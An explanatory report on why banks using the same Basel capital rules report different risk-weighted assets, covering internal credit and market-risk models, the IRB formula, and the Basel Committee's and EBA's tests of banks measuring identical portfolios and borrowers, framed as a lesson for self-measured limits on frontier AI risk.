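# Why banks applying the same Basel rules report different risk, and what it means for limits on frontier AI risk

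## How a bank's own models set its capital requirement

The Basel rules are international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Capital is a bank's own funds, mainly shares and retained earnings, which absorb losses before depositors and other creditors do. The rules set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets (RWA), which are the sum of a bank's loans and other exposures, each weighted by its risk. Large banks may calculate much of their RWA with their own models if their supervisor approves, and different models produce different results for the same positions. From 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the rules, published tests that showed how much the results differed. In 2017 it agreed on an output floor, which limits how much a bank's models can lower its capital requirement.

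A similar problem arises in capping the risk from frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at any given time) if each developer measures its own systems against the cap. Bank supervisors have let banks measure their own risk against limits since the 1990s and have published a good deal about the results.

### The minimum ratio as a ceiling on risk

An invented bank has assets of 250: company loans of 100, home mortgages of 100 and government bonds of 50. It funds 235 of this with deposits and other borrowing, and the remaining 15 with its own capital. Its RWA is the sum of its exposures after each is multiplied by a risk weight, a percentage that reflects how risky the exposure is. The table shows this calculation twice, once with weights that a rulebook might prescribe and once with lower weights that the bank's own model might produce.

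| Exposure | Amount | Rulebook weight | RWA | Model weight | RWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 20% | 20 |
| Government bonds | 50 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 250 | | 150 | | 80 |

The capital ratio is capital divided by RWA. For the same loans and capital, the ratio is 15/150, or 10%, with the rulebook's weights and 15/80, or nearly 19%, with the model's weights.

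The basic Basel minimum, capital of at least 8% of RWA, also sets a ceiling on a bank's risk. A bank with capital of 15 may carry RWA of at most 15 ÷ 0.08 = 187.5, or 12.5 times its capital. Under the rulebook's weights, the invented bank has RWA of 150 and can add company loans of 37.5 before it reaches the ceiling. Under its own weights, it has RWA of 80 and can add about 179 of these loans. The rules set the ceiling in RWA, so whoever calculates RWA has a large say in how much the bank can lend.

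For credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay, the Basel Committee offers banks two broad methods. Under the standardised approach, the rulebook fixes the risk weights. With its supervisor's approval, a bank can instead use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which its own estimates feed a formula set by the rules. As a result, Arnal and Lannoo (2026) note in *Do Not Blame Basel*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CEPS, a bank on the IRB approach can appear better capitalised than one on the standardised approach although it has no more capital to absorb losses.

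### From fixed weights to models

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of large industrial economies, created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Herstatt failed. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, mostly central banks and bank supervisors. Under its *Charter*, the Committee makes decisions by consensus, and they have no legal force. Members may set stricter rules than the Committee's standards, but they commit to putting the standards into their own countries' rules by an agreed date. South Africa's bank regulations, as reproduced by Acts Online, for example, require South African banks to use particular values in the Basel formula for particular kinds of loan. A bank must therefore follow its own country's version of the rules, and national supervisors decide whether its models are good enough.

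The Basel Committee introduced the first capital standard, later known as Basel I, in 1988. By its own account, it had two motives. The Latin American debt crisis had made members worry that the main international banks' capital ratios were deteriorating while risks grew, and differences between national requirements gave some countries' banks a competitive advantage. The standard required a capital ratio of 8% by the end of 1992. The Committee itself set one risk weight for each broad class of asset, so two banks with the same assets would report the same RWA.

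Weights of this kind are easy to check but coarse. Suppose one company has a 0.10% chance of defaulting within a year and another has a 5% chance. A rulebook with one weight for all companies requires the same capital against a loan to either, so the bank has a reason to prefer the weaker company, which pays more interest. The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) gives risk weights of about 30% and 150% for these two loans, if the bank expects to lose 45% of the loan in a default.

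The Basel rules first allowed banks to use their own models for trading risks. In January 1996 the Committee added a capital requirement for market risk, the risk of losses from movements in prices, exchange rates and interest rates, and let banks calculate it with their own models. The Committee had proposed a different approach in 1993 and changed course in April 1995. *Landmark development*, a commentary on the trade site Risk.net, treats that decision as a watershed in banking supervision. The amendment took effect at the end of 1997 and required models to meet quantitative and qualitative standards.

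Basel II, which the Committee released in June 2004 after almost six years of preparation, extended the idea to credit risk. The Committee said the framework was meant to make capital requirements reflect underlying risk better and to reward banks for improving how they measure and control it. The second aim explains much of the design. A bank that has to defend its default estimates to a supervisor must collect data, grade its borrowers consistently and check its grades against outcomes. The Committee wanted banks to do this anyway, so it set the overall level of requirements such that banks would still gain by moving to the more advanced methods. The Institute of International Finance, an association of large banks, also lobbied for the use of models during the negotiations.

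Arnal and Lannoo describe the decision to allow models as a balance between risk sensitivity, comparability and simplicity. They also point out that fixed weights can make banks harder to compare. If one bank lends only to the safest tenth of home buyers and another only to the riskiest, a single mortgage weight makes them look equally risky. Good models would show the difference. But this argument holds only if both banks' models would give the same risk estimate for the same borrower.

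### The formula for credit risk

A bank on the IRB approach does not design the whole calculation. It supplies some of the inputs, and the Committee has written the equation. The inputs for a company loan are:

- the probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within a year;
- the loss given default (LGD), the estimated share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower does default;
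- the exposure at default (EAD), the amount that the borrower will owe at that point, including likely further drawings on a credit line;
- the effective maturity (M), in years.

From these the formula gives K, the capital requirement per unit of exposure. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets it out in full, and with the terms slightly rearranged it reads:

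K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

RWA = 12.5 × K × EAD

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse.

The formula builds on the economist Robert Merton's model, in which a firm defaults when its assets become worth less than it owes. G(PD) converts the bank's estimate into that default threshold. A PD of 0.25% puts the threshold 2.81 standard deviations below the average outcome. G(0.999), which is 3.09, represents a state of the economy so bad that a worse one should come only once in a thousand years. R, the asset correlation, measures how closely the value of the borrower's assets follows the economy. The Committee ties R to PD, from 24% for the safest companies down to 12% for the riskiest, with a further reduction for small firms. N converts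 the combined figure into the probability that the borrower defaults in that very bad year.

Multiplying by LGD gives the expected loss in such a year. The formula then subtracts PD × LGD, the expected loss in an average year, because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses through interest margins and provisions and need capital only for the excess. The last factor adjusts for maturity, since a longer loan has more time to go bad before repayment. It equals 1 for a one-year loan and increases with maturity. Its slope b, which is (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)², is steeper for safe borrowers because their credit quality has more room to deteriorate. Finally, 12.5 is the inverse of 8%, so a bank whose capital is 8% of RWA holds K for each unit of exposure.

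The version of the approach a bank uses determines how many of the inputs it supplies. The fixed LGD values below come from the 2019 text of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* chapter on risk components.

| Input | Foundation version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Bank | Bank |
| LGD | Rulebook: 45% for senior claims without recognised collateral, 75% for subordinated claims | Bank |
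| EAD | Rulebook | Bank |
| M | Rulebook: normally 2.5 years | The loan's own maturity, under set rules |
| R, b and the 99.9% level | Rulebook | Rulebook |

Retail lending, such as mortgages and credit cards, has no foundation version, so a bank on the IRB approach estimates PD, LGD and EAD itself. The same chapter sets an input floor, or minimum value for an estimate, of 0.03% on the PD for companies and banks.

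According to the explanatory note, the Committee wanted the requirement for a loan to depend only on that loan, because a calculation that took account of each bank's whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. As a result, the formula ignores concentration, such as when a bank lends mostly to one industry, and leaves supervisors to deal with it separately. It also means that if two banks on the IRB approach report different requirements for the same loan, the difference must come from the inputs to the formula.

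The Basel rules also treat PD and LGD differently. Each bank reports an average PD, and the Basel Committee's formula converts it into a bad-year PD in the same way for every bank. The Committee considered a similar conversion for LGD but decided against it because banks' methods for estimating LGD were still evolving. Instead, it asked banks using the advanced version to estimate for themselves what LGD would be in a downturn. K is proportional to LGD, the input for which practice was least settled, so a bank that estimates an LGD one-third lower has a requirement one-third lower.

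The Committee expected errors in banks' own estimates, and gives protection against them as one reason for setting the confidence level as high as 99.9%. But this adds a margin for every bank, so it raises capital overall and does little to bring two banks' figures closer together.

### Two banks and one loan

Suppose Bank A and Bank B have each lent 100 to the same large company for 2.5 years, on identical terms, and both use the advanced version. Bank A estimates a PD of 0.25% and an LGD of 30%, while Bank B estimates 0.50% and 45%. Neither set of figures would look odd on its own.

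| Step | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation R | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| PD in the very bad year | 6.4% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year, per 100 lent | 1.92 | 4.40 |
| Less the loss in an average year | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Maturity factor | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| Capital required | 2.64 | 5.57 |
| Risk weight | 33% | 70% |

Bank B needs more than twice as much capital as Bank A for the same loan. With capital of 8, Bank A could lend at most about 303 in this way, and Bank B about 144.

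Raising the LGD from 30% to 45% raises the requirement by half, exactly in proportion. Doubling the PD raises it by only about 41%, because the bad-year PD grows more slowly than the average PD and the maturity factor shrinks. If both banks moved to the foundation version, each would have an LGD of 45%. Bank A's risk weight would rise to 49%, which matches the Basel Committee's illustrative table, and its capital would rise to 3.96. The gap between the banks' capital would fall from 2.9 to 1.6, and the remaining gap would come entirely from the difference in PD.

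### Trading requirements in 2012 and 2013

The Basel Committee ran its first tests on identical trading portfolios in 2012 and 2013, shortly after new market-risk rules came in. *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011) gave banks until the end of 2011 to comply. The Committee changed the rules because most banks' trading losses in the financial crisis had far exceeded the minimum capital that the old rules required.

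The calculation centers on value-at-risk (VaR), the bank's own estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a set probability. The rules used a period of ten days and a probability of 99%. A bank estimates VaR from recent market data, so the figure tends to be low after a calm year, even though losses may be about to start. The Basel Committee therefore added stressed VaR, the same measure calculated with data from a period of heavy losses. The Committee's *Interpretive issues with respect to the revisions to the market risk framework* (2011) discusses what counts as the required "continuous 12-month period of significant financial stress".

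VaR also misses much of the credit risk in traded bonds and similar instruments, which may look steady for years until the issuer fails. Banks with permission to model the risks specific to individual issuers therefore had to add an incremental risk charge, which covered defaults and downgrades. Most securitised products, whose payments come from pools of loans, received standardised charges because the Committee had not agreed that banks' models captured their risks. The Committee let banks model some of these products, known as correlation trading positions, but required the modelled charge to be at least a set percentage of the standardised one. The 2017 output floor sets the same kind of minimum for a bank's total RWA.

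Leaving out refinements, the requirement for an ordinary portfolio was:

multiplier × VaR + multiplier × stressed VaR + incremental risk charge

The supervisor set each bank's multiplier, which had to be at least 3. For example, if a bank's model gives a VaR of 10, a stressed VaR of 20 and an incremental risk charge of 15, a multiplier of 3 makes its capital requirement (3 × 10) + (3 × 20) + 15 = 105. If a second bank's model put the VaR of the same portfolio at 8 and its stressed VaR at 14, with the same incremental charge and multiplier, its requirement would be 81. The multiplier turns a total difference of 8 in the two risk measures into a difference of 24 in the requirements. If the supervisor set the first bank's multiplier at 4 instead, its requirement would rise to 135 without any change in the model or the portfolio. As with credit risk, multiplying the requirement by 12.5 gives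 RWA.

The rules also left several modelling decisions to the banks. A bank could, within limits, give recent market data more weight than older data. It could also omit from its VaR model a factor that it used in pricing, provided it could justify the omission.

### Risk-based and practice-based variation

Risk weighting is meant to give banks with different risks different capital requirements, so differences in risk weights between banks are not in themselves a fault. The Basel Committee's study of credit risk, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), separates two sources of these differences. The first, risk-based variation, reflects real differences in banks' customers and products, the collateral behind their loans, and the economies in which they lend. It also reflects differences in law, because a bank loses less when a borrower defaults in a country where it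 can seize collateral quickly.

Practice-based variation comes from the choices of banks or supervisors. Banks differ in how they define default, how they group borrowers into grades, what data they use when they have few defaults of their own, and how much caution they add to their estimates. Supervisors differ in what they approve, and countries differ in how they write the standards into law. The Basel rules deliberately allow some of this variation by giving national authorities explicit discretion on certain points and letting a bank move its portfolios onto the IRB approach in stages.

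The line between risk-based and other differences is less clear than the definitions suggest, even for Bank A and Bank B. If Bank A is better at recovering money from troubled borrowers, its lower LGD could be correct, and part of the gap on an identical loan would be risk-based. The Basel Committee acknowledges that such differences are difficult or impossible to assess from the available data. The more basic problem, which the Committee also concedes, is that nobody knows the true level of risk, so two banks may report the same RWA and both be wrong.

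Neither term refers to motive. Holding less capital frees resources for profitable business, so a bank always has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible estimates, and a dishonest bank could go lower still. Both would count as practice-based variation, as would honest disagreement, which can be wide for safe borrowers. Suppose a bank has 1,000 similar borrowers whose true PD is 0.50%. It should expect five defaults a year. Even if defaults were independent, the bank would see two or fewer in about one year out of eight, and from such a year alone it could reasonably estimate a PD of 0.25%. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, so a run of good years can mislead a bank more than this calculation implies. A low estimate alone is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. A case for deliberate understatement needs further evidence, such as errors that consistently favour the bank or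 that grow when its capital is short.

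## Tests in which banks measured the same trading portfolios

The Basel Committee had several banks measure identical trading positions in 2012 and 2013 to isolate practice-based variation, and published the results in January and December 2013. It calls such tests hypothetical portfolio exercises because the banks never buy the positions. Each bank enters the positions in its systems, runs its own models and reports the figures.

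### The January 2013 exercise

In the first test, 15 internationally active banks received 26 portfolios, mostly simple positions in shares, interest rates, currencies, commodities and credit. Over 20 trading days, the banks calculated VaR, stressed VaR and the incremental risk charge for defaults and downgrades. The Committee then worked out how much capital each bank would have needed for a diversified portfolio of these positions. One bank would have needed more than twice as much as another, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

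The Basel Committee divided the standard deviation of the banks' requirements by their mean to measure dispersion, and got 31%. Part of the dispersion came from supervisors, who set multipliers ranging from 3 to 5.5. When the Committee recalculated the requirements with a multiplier of 3 for every bank, dispersion fell to 23%.

The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributes about a quarter of the total variation to supervisors' multipliers. Some supervisors also restricted banks' models, for example by barring banks from offsetting one type of risk against another. These decisions usually raised the capital requirement, and supervisors typically did not disclose them, particularly when they concerned a single bank. An investor comparing two banks' published figures therefore could not tell whether the higher one reflected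 riskier positions, a more cautious model or a stricter supervisor.

### The December 2013 exercise

Seventeen banks from nine jurisdictions took part in the second test. Four were from the United States, one each from Canada and Japan, and the rest from Europe. They received 35 ordinary portfolios, of which 28 were individual strategies and seven were combinations of these. They also received seven correlation trading portfolios, which hold securitised credit products and their hedges. Some portfolios were the same as in the first test, while others contained more complex products.

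The banks ran their models from 3 to 14 June. They first reported each portfolio's market value, which helped the Basel Committee spot a bank that had entered a position wrongly. The Committee asked banks about doubtful outliers and removed those they could not confirm or correct. It also excluded every model that lacked supervisory approval. The banks answered questionnaires about their methods, and in September international teams of supervisors visited six of them to ask why their results differed.

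Two of the combined portfolios mixed all the asset classes, one with only the less complex strategies and the other with all 28. The table gives the resulting capital requirements, in millions of euros, with the supervisors' actual multipliers and with every multiplier set to 3.

| | Simpler portfolio, actual multipliers | Simpler portfolio, multipliers of 3 | Broadest portfolio, actual multipliers | Broadest portfolio, multipliers of 3 |
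|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Highest | 18.5 | 18.5 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Mean | 13.2 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Dispersion | 24% | 26% | 26% | 30% |

For the broadest portfolio, the highest capital requirement was about three times the lowest. With the same capital, the bank with the lowest requirement could have held about three times as much of this portfolio as the bank with the highest.

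Setting all multipliers to 3 narrowed the results in the first test but slightly increased dispersion in the second. This is partly because removing a supervisor's add-on can only lower a requirement, so the mean falls and the same spread becomes larger relative to it. This explains nearly all of the change for the simpler portfolio. For the broadest portfolio, the standard deviation also rose, which is possible only if the larger add-ons had tended to go to banks whose models gave lower figures.

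Suppose two banks' models give 10 and 15 for the same portfolio. If the first bank's supervisor sets a multiplier of 4.5 and the second's sets 3, both requirements are 45. If the multipliers are swapped, the requirements are 30 and 67.5. Add-ons can therefore cancel or enlarge the differences between models, depending on which banks receive them. In the second test, they cancelled some of the difference but did not reliably correct low figures. The lowest requirement for the broadest portfolio was €6.3 million under both calculations, so the bank that reported it had no add-on.

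The range of multipliers had also narrowed since the first test, to between 3 and 4.2 for VaR and between 3 and 4.5 for stressed VaR. The Basel Committee concluded that the effect of supervisors' choices can change over time. It attributed the vast majority of the variation in the second test to the modelling freedom that the Basel rules gave banks.

### Why the banks' figures differed

To find the causes, the Committee compared the banks' results with their answers about methods. It tested whether banks that made a particular choice tended to report higher or lower figures, and used its own judgement where the statistics were weak.

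The length of the data history, including how much weight the bank gave to recent days, was one of the two strongest influences on VaR. The other was how the bank combined general market risk with the risks specific to individual issuers. A bank that estimates a loss of 6 from general risk and 8 from specific risk gets 14 if it adds them, but 10 (the square root of 6² + 8²) if it treats them as unrelated.

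Results for the incremental risk charge depended most on the probabilities of default that banks assumed and on how strongly they expected borrowers to get into trouble together. They also depended on whether a bank modelled downgrades from movements in credit spreads or from a table of how often ratings change. The Basel Committee found that the treatment of downgrades drove most of the variation in this charge, more than the treatment of defaults did. After the first test, the Committee had suspected that the charge's 99.9% confidence level was a cause, because losses so far out in the tail are hard to estimate. In the second test, it had the banks recalculate the charge for their largest diversified portfolio at 99%, the level used for VaR. The results were not materially different, so the confidence level may not be a significant cause.

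The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that works with national bank supervisors, ran a parallel test of the same portfolios with 13 EU banks. Nine of these banks were also in the Basel Committee's sample, so the two tests are not independent. In the EBA's *Report on variability of Risk Weighted Assets for Market Risk Portfolios* (2013), average dispersion was 33% for VaR, 44% for stressed VaR and 77% for the incremental risk charge. For portfolios of company debt alone, dispersion in the incremental risk charge was 38%. Part of the difference arose because some jurisdictions let banks leave government debt out of the charge.

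The Basel Committee also tested how much of the VaR variation came from a few standard choices. Each bank supplied the daily profits and losses that its systems calculated for the test portfolios over the same one-year period. The Committee then calculated a VaR from each bank's series, using the same data period, the same method of picking the relevant loss, and the same scaling from a one-day loss to a ten-day loss. Variation between the banks fell by about a third.

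The rest of the variation in VaR came from the profit-and-loss histories, because the banks calculated different gains and losses for the same portfolio on the same past days. Rules that fixed all three choices would therefore have left about two-thirds of the variation in place.

The EBA made a similar calculation for ten banks that all used historical simulation, a method that applies past market movements to today's positions. Using the same calculation for all ten reduced dispersion by about 30% for individual portfolios and 50% for combined ones, although dispersion rose for four of the 35 portfolios. The EBA urged caution because the sample was small. It found that banks' VaR figures differed mainly because the size of their daily profits and losses differed, and much less because those profits and losses followed different patterns.

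According to the EBA, banks also lacked a common way to model certain risks, such as the gap between the price of a bond and the price of insurance against its default. These prices usually move together. If a bank's model treats them as a single risk, a bond with matching insurance appears almost riskless, whereas a model that uses separate price histories for the two will show a possible loss.

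### Single positions and diversified portfolios

The widest differences appeared in individual strategies, including some very simple ones. For futures on the FTSE 100, the index of large British companies, the highest VaR was three times the lowest. Results often varied more for complex products, but one complex option on European shares produced less variation than the simpler share portfolios.

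The banks' figures varied less for broader portfolios. The Basel Committee explained that peculiarities in how a bank models one position matter less when the portfolio contains many others. A bank that gives a high figure for shares may give a low one for interest rates. Suppose the dispersion of banks' figures is 40% for each of four equally large positions, and a bank's figure for one position is unrelated to its figures for the others. If each bank adds its four figures, the dispersion of the totals is 20%. In practice the dispersion falls by less, because some modelling choices affect every position. A short data history, for example, may lower all of a bank's figures.

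Banks also disagreed about how much combining positions reduces risk. The diversification benefit is how far a portfolio's measured risk falls below the sum of its parts' risks, because the parts do not all lose money at the same time. For the broadest portfolio, the banks' benefit ranged from 60% to 87% for VaR and stressed VaR, and from 31% to 79% for the incremental risk charge. If the parts' risks add up to 100, a benefit of 60% leaves a portfolio risk of 40, while a benefit of 87% leaves 13.

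The Committee considered the results for combined portfolios the most important, because banks generally calculate their requirements at that level. This is reasonable for a large bank that trades in every market. A bank that specialises in one kind of position would benefit less from this averaging, and its requirement could depend heavily on how it models that position.

### A floor built from the banks' own estimates

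Ten of the 17 banks also measured the correlation trading portfolios. These hold slices of the credit risk in a pool of companies, along with hedges. The holder of a slice loses money only when defaults in the pool pass a set level. Most of the banks were winding down this business, which dated largely from before the 2008 crisis, but it could still require a lot of capital.

Banks calculated the main charge with the comprehensive risk measure, a model that estimates losses over one year at a confidence level of 99.9%. Its results varied more than those for VaR, stressed VaR or the incremental risk charge. A single modelling choice could have a very large effect. For example, one portfolio contained a slice that matured in December 2014, about 18 months after the test. Three banks calculated losses on the slice as it would stand a year later, with about six months left. It would then lose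 money only if about 13 companies in the pool had defaulted, assuming, as the Basel Committee did, that each default costs 60% of the amount owed. The other seven banks kept the slice's remaining life constant, so a general fall in credit quality could also cause losses.

The three banks reported charges of 12%, 14% and 23% of the median. The other seven banks' charges ranged from 45% to 1,291%. Strangely, for a few portfolios the first method also produced a ten-day VaR that exceeded the same bank's estimate of losses over a year at a higher confidence level. In the most extreme case, the VaR was 43 times as large.

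The rules set a floor for this modelled charge at 8% of the standardised charge for the same positions. The standardised charge varied more than any other measure in the test, although one would expect banks to agree closely on it. Its dispersion in the EBA's sample was 133%, compared with 81% for the modelled charge.

The cause was the banks' own estimates of PDs and LGDs. All ten banks calculated the standardised charge with a formula set by the rules, but the formula used the estimates each bank had made for its loans under the IRB approach. The floor therefore depended on the banks' credit-risk models.

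A floor of this kind can widen the gap between banks' requirements. Suppose two banks' models give charges of 4 and 12 for the same portfolio, and their standardised charges are 60 and 240. Floors set at 8% of the standardised charges would be 4.8 and 19.2. Both exceed the modelled charges, so they become the requirements, and the second bank's requirement is four times the first's, up from three times without the floor. If the rulebook instead fixed a floor of 10 for this portfolio, the requirements would be 10 and 12.

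The Basel Committee also concluded that floors in general may not reduce variation between banks if they are based on modelled inputs. The test gives less evidence about how much difference this floor made in practice. The floor took effect in only four of 68 cases, and in one of those it raised the bank's charge by 960% without narrowing the range of requirements across banks. But four of the ten banks said that the floor determined the charge on their real portfolios. In October 2013 the Committee proposed to stop banks from using models for these positions.

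### Limits of the 2013 tests

The difference between four cases in 68 and four banks in ten shows why the Basel Committee warned against using the tests to judge actual variation. A hypothetical portfolio contains far fewer positions than a bank actually holds, and the bank may never trade some of them. The tests show how far requirements could differ for the same risk, but not how far they do differ across banks' real businesses. Seventeen banks are also too few to rank the causes with much confidence.

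The Committee did not judge which models were correct or how much variation would be acceptable. It argued that some variation is desirable, because banks could create financial instability if they all modelled risk the same way. A bank whose result is far from the median is not necessarily wrong.

Having banks measure identical positions removes variation caused by real differences in risk, but it cannot separate honest disagreement from deliberate understatement. The three banks described above reported low charges because they chose a method that their supervisors had approved. The test was not designed to show whether they chose it because it lowered their requirements.

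### Tests of other models and new rules

After the 2013 tests, the Committee proposed new trading rules that would narrow banks' choices. The rules would replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond a set point, and fix several of the modelling choices that had made results vary, including the observation period and the weighting of data. They would also limit the diversification benefit and remove downgrades from the model for default risk.

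Before adopting the draft rules, the Basel Committee tested them on hypothetical portfolios. *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical portfolio exercise* (2014) reports that the new measures varied about as much between banks as the old ones. This fits the earlier finding that most of the variation in VaR came from differences in the banks' profit-and-loss histories, since expected shortfall, one of the new measures, also depends on estimates of what a portfolio would lose. Unfamiliarity with the new rules may also have contributed, as only a small proportion of the banks calculated some of the new charges correctly. The test was partly meant to find where the draft was unclear.

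A 2015 report extended the method to counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a derivative contract defaults while it owes the bank money. The amount owed changes with the market, so banks simulate thousands of market paths and estimate the average exposure over time. Nineteen banks from ten jurisdictions did this for the same simple contracts. For diversified sets of contracts, most results lay between 50% and 150% of the median, which the Basel Committee considered roughly similar to the variation in its earlier tests.

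One familiar cause of the differences was the choice of stressed period. Banks used either 2008–09 or 2011–12 to calculate exposure under stress, and those that used 2008–09 generally reported higher figures. Results varied less among banks that updated their models more often, and typically also among those that simulated at least 5,000 paths. But results varied more among banks that divided the future into finer time steps, because each extra step gave their models another point at which to differ.

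### Current results in the European Union

The EBA now runs a market-risk exercise every year, and EU law requires supervisors to use such comparisons to review banks' models. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers all the EU banking groups with internal models for market risk, a total of 43 banks from 13 jurisdictions.

The EBA's main measure is interquartile dispersion. This is the difference between the results that mark off the highest and lowest quarters of banks, divided by the sum of those two results. For example, if the results are 86 and 114, the dispersion is 28/200, or 14%. The table shows the average dispersions for the 2025 exercise and the gap each implies between a bank at the upper mark and one at the lower.

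| Measure | Interquartile dispersion | Upper result compared with lower |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | 14% | About 1.3 times |
| Stressed VaR | 27% | About 1.7 times |
| Incremental risk charge | 43% | About 2.5 times |
| Approximate capital requirement | 21% | About 1.5 times |
| Approximate capital requirement, multipliers of 3 | 19% | About 1.5 times |

These figures are not comparable with those from 2013. The EBA's measure leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, where the largest differences are, so it normally gives a smaller number than the standard deviation divided by the mean. The approximate capital requirement also omits the incremental risk charge, which varies most.

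The EBA's own series is better evidence of change. Between the 2017 and 2025 exercises, average VaR dispersion fell from 41% to 11% for currencies and from 27% to 17% for credit spreads. It also fell for interest rates and shares, but rose from 13% to 15% for commodities. A notice carried by Hungary's central bank (MNB, 2026) quotes the EBA's summary that dispersion is stable and relatively low, which describes VaR better than the other measures. Stressed VaR dispersion rose from 21% to 27% in the latest exercise, and dispersion in the incremental risk charge has stayed between 42% and 45% since 2021.

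Some of the decline may also come from better tests rather than closer agreement on risk. The EBA added simpler instruments in 2019, partly because the original ones had little in common with what smaller banks traded. In the 2025 exercise, dispersion in the banks' initial valuations of currency instruments fell from 19% to 3%, mainly because the EBA had clarified confusing instructions for entering one type of contract.

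The EBA found the same broad causes as in 2013. Stressed VaR varied less among banks that used the same stressed period. When the EBA calculated VaR itself from the banks' profit-and-loss data, dispersion tended to fall but did not disappear.

The EU exercise, unlike the Basel Committee's tests, leads to follow-up at individual banks. The EBA sends national supervisors a list of outliers, and the supervisors ask the banks to explain them. In 2025, banks and supervisors justified most of the deviations to the EBA's satisfaction, but a few remained unexplained.

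According to regalert.today (2025), a site that summarises new regulation, the EBA plans to interrupt its series for internal models in 2026 and collect market-risk data from banks with internal models only under the standardised approach, because the EU has postponed the new trading rules. The EBA already measures dispersion under that approach in a companion report for 2025. Some dispersion is likely even under the standardised approach, because the rulebook fixes the weights but banks use their own pricing models to estimate how sensitive each position is to market movements.

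## Tests in which banks rated the same borrowers

A bank can check its estimates for a trading portfolio against each day's profits and losses. Estimates for loans are much harder to check, because most borrowers repay and the largest ones almost never default. Loans also matter more to the capital ratio. In 2012, credit risk accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in large banks' RWA, and market risk for about a tenth. In July 2013, the Basel Committee published the results of a test in which banks rated the same borrowers.

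### The July 2013 exercise

Thirty-two banks from 13 jurisdictions took part: 17 from Europe, seven from North America and eight from Asia and Australia. The Basel Committee gave them a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Bankers call loans to such borrowers wholesale lending, as opposed to retail lending to households and small firms. Many participants had lent to the same companies because the companies came from a database of syndicated loans, which several banks make together.

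Each bank reported its PD for each borrower as of June 2012. Banks that used the advanced version of the IRB approach also reported their estimates of LGD in a downturn. Most of the LGDs were for a hypothetical senior unsecured loan, which has no collateral but ranks ahead of subordinated debt. Differences in collateral therefore could not explain why the banks' LGDs for this loan differed.

Banks could give estimates only for borrowers to which they had a real exposure. The Basel Committee wanted the figures that banks used to calculate RWA, and expected banks to take more care over these. A bank that has never lent to a company would have to produce a PD just for the test, probably from public information. A lender knows the borrower better, and its estimate affects how much capital it needs. Its supervisor can also compare the answer with the bank's records, so giving the Committee a more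 cautious figure than the one the bank normally used would be risky. The trading tests lacked this safeguard because they included positions that some banks would never hold.

The condition reduced the amount of data. The Committee received 611 PDs for governments (about 13 per borrower), 1,754 for banks (about 23) and 8,660 for companies (about seven). It excluded most borrowers that had fewer than four estimates, and any that a participating bank already considered to be in default. The condition may also hide some disagreement. A bank that thinks a company is too risky will often refuse to lend to it, so its high PD is missing from the results.

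### Agreement on ranking and disagreement on level

The Basel Committee ranked the borrowers by each bank's PDs, ranked them again by the median PD of all the banks, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlations were generally high, particularly for governments, although a few banks were exceptions. When two borrowers differed in quality, banks usually agreed on which was riskier.

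The banks agreed much less on how risky each borrower was. Suppose one bank gives three companies PDs of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, and another gives them 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. The rankings are identical, but the second bank needs more capital against every loan. The minimum capital ratio depends on the level of the estimates, so agreement on ranking does not make two banks' ratios comparable.

Some banks also tended to give lower PDs to borrowers from their own region. They may have known these borrowers better or been too optimistic about them, and the test could not show which.

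The banks' LGD estimates differed widely. For many governments, the middle half of the estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. With the same PD, a bank with an LGD of 45% needs three times as much capital as one with an LGD of 15%. The range was narrower when the borrowers were banks or companies, although a few estimates for bank borrowers were very far apart.

Within each bank, by contrast, LGDs hardly varied. Many banks used only a few values, and some gave nearly every borrower in a class the same one. The Basel Committee compared this to the foundation version of the IRB approach, except that each bank set its own value. A low value reduces the capital requirement for every loan in the class, so the effect does not average out across a large portfolio.

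The Committee then tested how much PDs and LGDs each contributed to the differences in risk weights. It measured how far each bank's typical risk weight lay from the median and took the standard deviation across banks. It repeated the calculation after giving every bank the median PD for each borrower, and again after giving every bank the median LGD.

| Estimates used | Governments | Banks | Companies, hypothetical loans | Companies, actual syndicated loans |
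|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' own PDs and LGDs | 110% | 43% | 22% | 23% |
| Same PD for every bank | 57% | 31% | 16% | 20% |
| Same LGD for every bank | 31% | 24% | 14% | 16% |

Removing the differences in LGD narrowed the results more in every class, reducing the spread by about 70% for governments, 45% for banks and 30% to 35% for companies. The last two columns show that banks' risk weights varied just as much for syndicated loans they had actually made, which suggests that the spread didn't arise because banks were careless about hypothetical loans.

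For companies, the separate effects of PD and LGD combine to roughly the total spread, as they would if the two were unrelated. For governments, the separate spreads of 57% and 31% would combine to only about 65% if PD and LGD were unrelated, but the actual spread was 110%. This suggests that banks giving governments high PDs also tended to give them high LGDs.

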